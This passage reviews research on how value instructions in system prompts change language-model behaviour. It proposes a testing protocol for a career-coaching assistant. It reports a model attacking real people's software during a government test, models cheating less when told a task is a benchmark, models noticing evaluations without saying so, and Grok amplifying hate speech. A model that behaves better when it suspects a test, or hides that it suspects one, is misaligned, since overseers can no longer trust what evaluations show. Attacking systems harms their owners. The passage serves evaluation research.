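The self-confrontation experiment may have more in common with the models than the priming experiments do. After explaining why their peers held certain values, some students may have worked out which other values such people would hold and ranked the new list accordingly, whether or not their own priorities had changed. The students and the models would then show the same pattern for a similar reason, because both have learned what kind of person tends to hold which values. Researchers could test this by asking another group of students to rank the values as such a person would.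 If their rankings matched those from 2009, the original result could be explained without a conflict between motives.

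## From questionnaire answers to conduct: system prompts as an alignment tool, 2025 to 2026

The 2009 priming experiments mostly measured people's behaviour, but nearly all the evidence about value prompts comes from models' answers to questions. Even Yehudai's behaviour questionnaires collected only answers about hypothetical behaviour. The company with the career-coaching assistant needs to know whether a line about achievement in the system prompt changes the help its users get, and whether it disadvantages anyone else.

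### Do stated values predict choices?

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models without value prompts on 56 of Schwartz's value items in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. Each model first stated how far it agreed with a value, then separately chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The choice contradicted the stated view in 14% of the 7,392 cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between.

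Shen and colleagues call these gaps alarming, partly because their main measure makes them look larger. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.56 on this measure, an F1 score that counts only how well the two sets of answers agree on which values to reject. Models reject only 20% to 30% of the values. If both sets of answers accepted 75% of the values and were otherwise unrelated, they would conflict in 37.5% of cases. Compared with that baseline, stated values predict these choices imperfectly but much better than chance.

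The direction of the mismatches differed between models. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then picked the action that went against it. In all but 36 of its 1,421, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then picked the action that supported it. Some mismatches reflect the model-written options more than the model being tested. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, but many loyal people would do the same.

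People are not very consistent either. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared Portrait Values Questionnaire scores with choices in dilemmas taken from Reddit. The two correlated at 0.32 on average in ten models and 0.41 in 47 people. Each correlation is calculated across only ten values, so the difference is weak evidence that people are more consistent than models.

Written advice is closer to what a coaching assistant produces. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, GPT-4o stated which of the ten values it would encourage in each of 4,941 situations, then wrote a reply to the person asking. A judge model identified the values in each reply, and their match with the stated values was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Asking GPT-4o to reason in four steps before replying lowered the match to 0.42. Two of the three other models also did worse after reasoning, while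 Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better.

GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. GPT-4o wasn't told to hold any particular value in the experiment, but the results suggest that a line about achievement in a system prompt could make ambition prominent in a model's reasoning without changing its advice much.

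The gap between a model's answers and its conduct can also matter outside advice. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

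### Personas change self-descriptions more than behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that gave 12 models a persona that was either agreeable or good at self-control. (Pengrui Han is not the Jongwook Han who tested GPT-4o's values.) They wrote each persona in three styles. The models filled in personality questionnaires and then did a task that should reflect the trait.

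To test the agreeable persona, the researchers gave the model moral dilemmas. The model answered each one, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. To test the self-controlled persona, they had the model play a card game in which it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others would lose them.

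The analysis used scores to predict whether the model had been given the persona, rather than the other way round. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A figure of 37 means that the odds of the persona being present were 37 times higher when the score was one standard deviation higher, and a figure of 1 means that the score did not help predict whether it was present.

| Persona | Self-reported trait | Behaviour in the task |
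|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-controlled | 9 to 18 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

The persona was evident in the models' questionnaire answers but hardly showed in their behaviour. This is the clearest evidence that a prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. However, the study tested personality traits rather than Schwartz's values, and its tasks may be poor tests of those traits, since an agreeable person, for example, can be kind to someone without adopting their moral views. The analysis also pooled the models, so a persona that made some of them bolder and others more cautious would seem to have no effect.

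The researchers also report that the self-control persona reduced agreeableness, a trait it didn't target, but their figures can't show that agreeableness fell. The regression included all six trait scores at once, so a negative coefficient means only that, among answers with the same scores on the other traits, less agreeable ones were more likely to come from the persona. Agreeableness itself may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

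*Knowing But Not Doing* gives a more favourable picture of value prompts. Each of its 15,000 questions offered four actions, each expressing a different value. When asked which action best reflected a given value, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value, which the paper calls "role-play resistance". Gemini had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. The models still picked the matching action about 85% of the time or more, compared with 25% for random choice.

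The two studies probably disagree because one task made the link to the trait obvious and the other didn't. A model can match "achievement" to an action that someone wrote to express achievement. Nothing in a card game mentions self-control, so the model has to apply the trait without a cue from the task. If this is right, a line about achievement in a system prompt will have more effect when a user asks whether to apply for a promotion than when the user asks for help with a message to a colleague. Side effects on third parties would mostly arise in the second kind of request, but neither study tells us whether they do, because neither reports what happened to the opposing value.

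### Do particular values make a model more harmful?

Much of the evidence on harm comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to match 154 profiles of Schwartz's values. They also tried putting the values in the prompt instead. The models then completed sentences chosen to invite toxic text or insulting descriptions of social groups.

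| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxic completions | Negative portrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Values in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuned on values | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions (two datasets) | 4.9% and 5.9% | 15.9% and 15.5% |

Fine-tuning on values nearly doubled the rate of toxic text, while prompting barely changed it. Prompting doubled the rate of negative portrayals, but so did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions unrelated to values. The increase may therefore have little to do with the values in the prompts.

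Choi and colleagues then looked at which values were associated with which harms across the 154 fine-tuned models. Models that put more weight on power produced more hate speech and discrimination, as one might expect, but less deception, violence and invasion of privacy. Sexual content was more common in models that put more weight on hedonism and less common in those that put more weight on achievement. Universalism had one of the strongest positive associations with both deception and unethical political campaigning.

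From the value circle, one would probably have expected deception to be associated with power, not universalism. The researchers suggest that the power result reflects the training data, in which arguments appealing to power often called for preventing violence. Here, learned associations produced a side effect that one would not predict from the motives behind the value.

One more experiment did test prompts, which told models to disregard the value linked to a harm. For requests involving deception, for instance, the prompt said to disregard universalism. Across three newer models and three kinds of request, this lowered harmfulness by 0.07 to 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and eight of the nine decreases were significant. However, the experiment didn't include a control prompt to disregard an unrelated value, such as tradition, so any instruction to disregard a value might have made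 the models more cautious.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, separated prompting from training more carefully. The system prompt told the model to express one of 15 everyday values, such as honesty, humour or creativity, and the training rewarded answers that expressed it. The models then wrote essays, poems and other texts about 212 political topics. The table shows how often the texts expressed the target value in the three fully trained chat models.

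| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The prompt accounted for most of the effect in all three. Arora and colleagues measured harm only with prompting and training together, so the next results can't be attributed to the prompt alone. Across all the models, steering toward empathy, honesty or legality increased refusals of harmful requests, while steering toward deception or violence reduced them. Steering toward creativity reduced refusals more than either deception or violence did. This fits the circle, which places creativity under self-direction, opposite obedience to rules. Another possible explanation is that a model told to be creative may treat a harmful request as an invitation to write fiction.

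All 15 values also led to more empathetic language and more validation of the user. Because every value produced this side effect, it can't depend on a value's position on the circle, and the same is true of the shift common to GPT-4o's personas. But these models became warmer, whereas GPT-4o's benevolence fell under almost any profile, possibly because Arora's prompts asked the assistant to express a value while the GPT-4o prompts gave it somebody else's profile. That would support the idea that benevolence fell because GPT-4o left its assistant character, though the models and measures differ too much to be sure.

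Training a model to change its questionnaire answers can also change its judgements of people's behaviour. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small models to give the lowest rating to statements about one value while keeping their usual ratings for the others. They then showed the models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. On average, the models' judgements moved towards those expected of someone who cares less about that value, by 5% to 19% on the researchers' measure. Lowering achievement had the expected effect in all three models, but lowering conformity did not have it in any of them.

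This study had a good control, a copy of each model trained on the same questions with its ratings unchanged. But the training deliberately held the other nine values in place, so the study can't show how they would have changed otherwise. The result also doesn't carry over to prompts, because prompts don't change the model's weights.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The best-known case of a few lines in a prompt changing a deployed model's behaviour involved Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologised and attributed the replies to an update to code outside the language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

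xAI tested parts of the instructions separately and blamed three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

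None of the lines told Grok to express hatred of any group, so this was a side effect. The episode can't test the circle, because the prediction depends on which value one assigns to the instructions. The circle predicts a rise in universalism, the next value along, if being unafraid to offend counts as self-direction, but a fall if it counts as power. Universalism seems to have fallen in Grok's replies, though nobody measured its ten values before and after the update. The public heard about this change only because it went badly wrong.

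The second instruction could also explain the behavior more simply, without involving values, because a model that copies the tone of an extremist thread will sound extremist. Testing the lines separately, as xAI did, is the right way to distinguish between such explanations, but xAI named the lines in its statement without giving results for each one.

### When a model suspects a test

Like the participants in the 2009 experiments, a model may guess what a test is for. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

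A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as usual, but it may also behave better than it would with real users, which could hide a prompt's side effects. Suppose that a model helps third parties 90% of the time when it suspects a test, whatever its prompt. When it suspects nothing, it helps them 60% of the time with a neutral prompt and 45% with an achievement prompt. The true side effect is a fall of 15 points, but if the model suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the measured fall will be only 0.6 points.

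The newest models show some evidence of such behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut cheating only from 57% to 53% in the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures cover a single task.

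Anthropic's own audits also suggest that test awareness affects behaviour, but they don't show how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

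Asking the model won't settle whether it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

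"Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" is an odd thing for a real customer to write, and adding a questionnaire makes the experiment even more obvious. If a value prompt makes a model more likely to treat the exchange as a test than the comparison prompt does, that alone could produce a difference in its responses.

### Four forecasts for the career coach

The table applies the circle's four predictions to a system prompt that tells the assistant to value achievement. The coaching company could check each one.

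| Prediction | Forecast for the assistant | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target value rises | Advice puts more weight on success | Good for wording, weaker for conduct |
| Neighbouring values rise | Advice also puts more weight on status, pay and pleasure | Fair for status and pay, poor for pleasure |
| The opposing value falls | The assistant does less for colleagues and other third parties | Weak, and untested in conduct |
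| Orthogonal values stay put | Advice about risk, rules and independence doesn't change | Poor for any single prompt |

The first forecast is the most likely to hold, but the effect may be small. GPT-4o's achievement score rose only slightly under its achievement prompt, and models often drop ambition from their final replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got their best match between advice and a user's values by combining a prompt with further training, which suggests that a prompt alone doesn't achieve the full effect.

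The same GPT-4o prompt raised power but lowered hedonism, though both values neighbour achievement. This makes sense for a coach, since ambitious people often put off pleasure to work. An assistant told to value achievement may well mention salary and job titles more often, but there's no good reason to expect it to recommend more holidays.

The third forecast matters most to people who never agreed to use the product. The human priming experiments give it little support, and GPT-4o's benevolence hardly fell. But its universalism fell much further, so the company should look for harm to strangers as well as to colleagues. Help for colleagues will probably fall slightly or not at all when it has no downside for the user, but it could fall further when it gets in the way of the user's success. No published experiment appears to have tested this on what an assistant does for a third party.

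The fourth forecast is the most likely to fail. The achievement prompt raised GPT-4o's self-direction far more than it raised achievement. A user might notice this as advice to go freelance or ignore the boss. A company that checked only achievement and benevolence would have missed the two largest changes, in universalism and self-direction.

### A check worth running

The company can test all four forecasts by giving the assistant the same requests under five versions of its system prompt.

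| Line added to the system prompt | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the unprompted baseline and shows the whole change users would get |
| An irrelevant line of the same length | Shows how much any added line changes the answers |
| Value achievement | The line the company wants to use |
| Value stimulation | Shows whether any added value crowds out helping |
| Value benevolence | Shows whether the test can detect a change in helping at all |

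If the company plans to use a persona, the irrelevant line should also describe one, such as someone with brown hair. Each value also needs several wordings, because a result that appears with only one wording may have little to do with the value. Comparing the achievement line with the irrelevant one tests the theory.

The requests should be real or realistic, and should allow the assistant to help or neglect someone else. For example, a user might ask for an email presenting a team project to a director, and the company could count how often the draft credits the colleague who did half the work. Each request should come in two versions, one where giving credit does the user no harm and one where it might lose them a promotion. Comparing the two would help distinguish competing motives from playing an ungenerous character.

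People who don't know which prompt produced a reply should rate how strongly it expresses each of the ten values, rather than rank the values. The company should keep the raw ratings as well as the centred ones. Asking the model to fill in a values questionnaire takes little extra work, but it can't replace rating its replies.

Small samples were a weakness of the human experiments, but they are easy to avoid here. If drafts credit the colleague 60% of the time when the prompt contains the irrelevant line, an experiment needs about 385 different requests per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, and about 1,530 for a fall to 55%. Using the same requests under every prompt reduces these numbers somewhat. Repeating one request a thousand times helps much less, because it shows only how the model handles that request.

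The company should also write down in advance which values it expects to fall. With nine untargeted values and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% if the tests are independent. The company should retest any unexpected change, such as a fall in security, on new requests before acting on it.

Testing with requests that set values against each other will make side effects easier to find, but it will also make those effects look more common than they are. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that 25% of those asking for personal advice involved a conflict between values. If a line promoting achievement reduced help by 10 points in such requests and nowhere else, the average fall across all personal advice would be 2.5 points. Both the 10-point fall and the 2.5-point average are worth reporting,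 since a small average can hide a serious effect on a few people.

The model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is harder to deal with. The company could repeat the check with a line saying that the conversation is a benchmark, as peralice did. If the line changes the results, the model's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If the results stay the same, the model may be unaffected by tests, or it may have suspected one all along. Real conversations give the model less reason to suspect a test, so a better check is to use the achievement line with a small random share of real users, with their consent, once the laboratory test has found no serious harm.

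The results apply only to the version of the model the company tested. The company has to run the check again whenever the provider updates the model, even if the system prompt hasn't changed.
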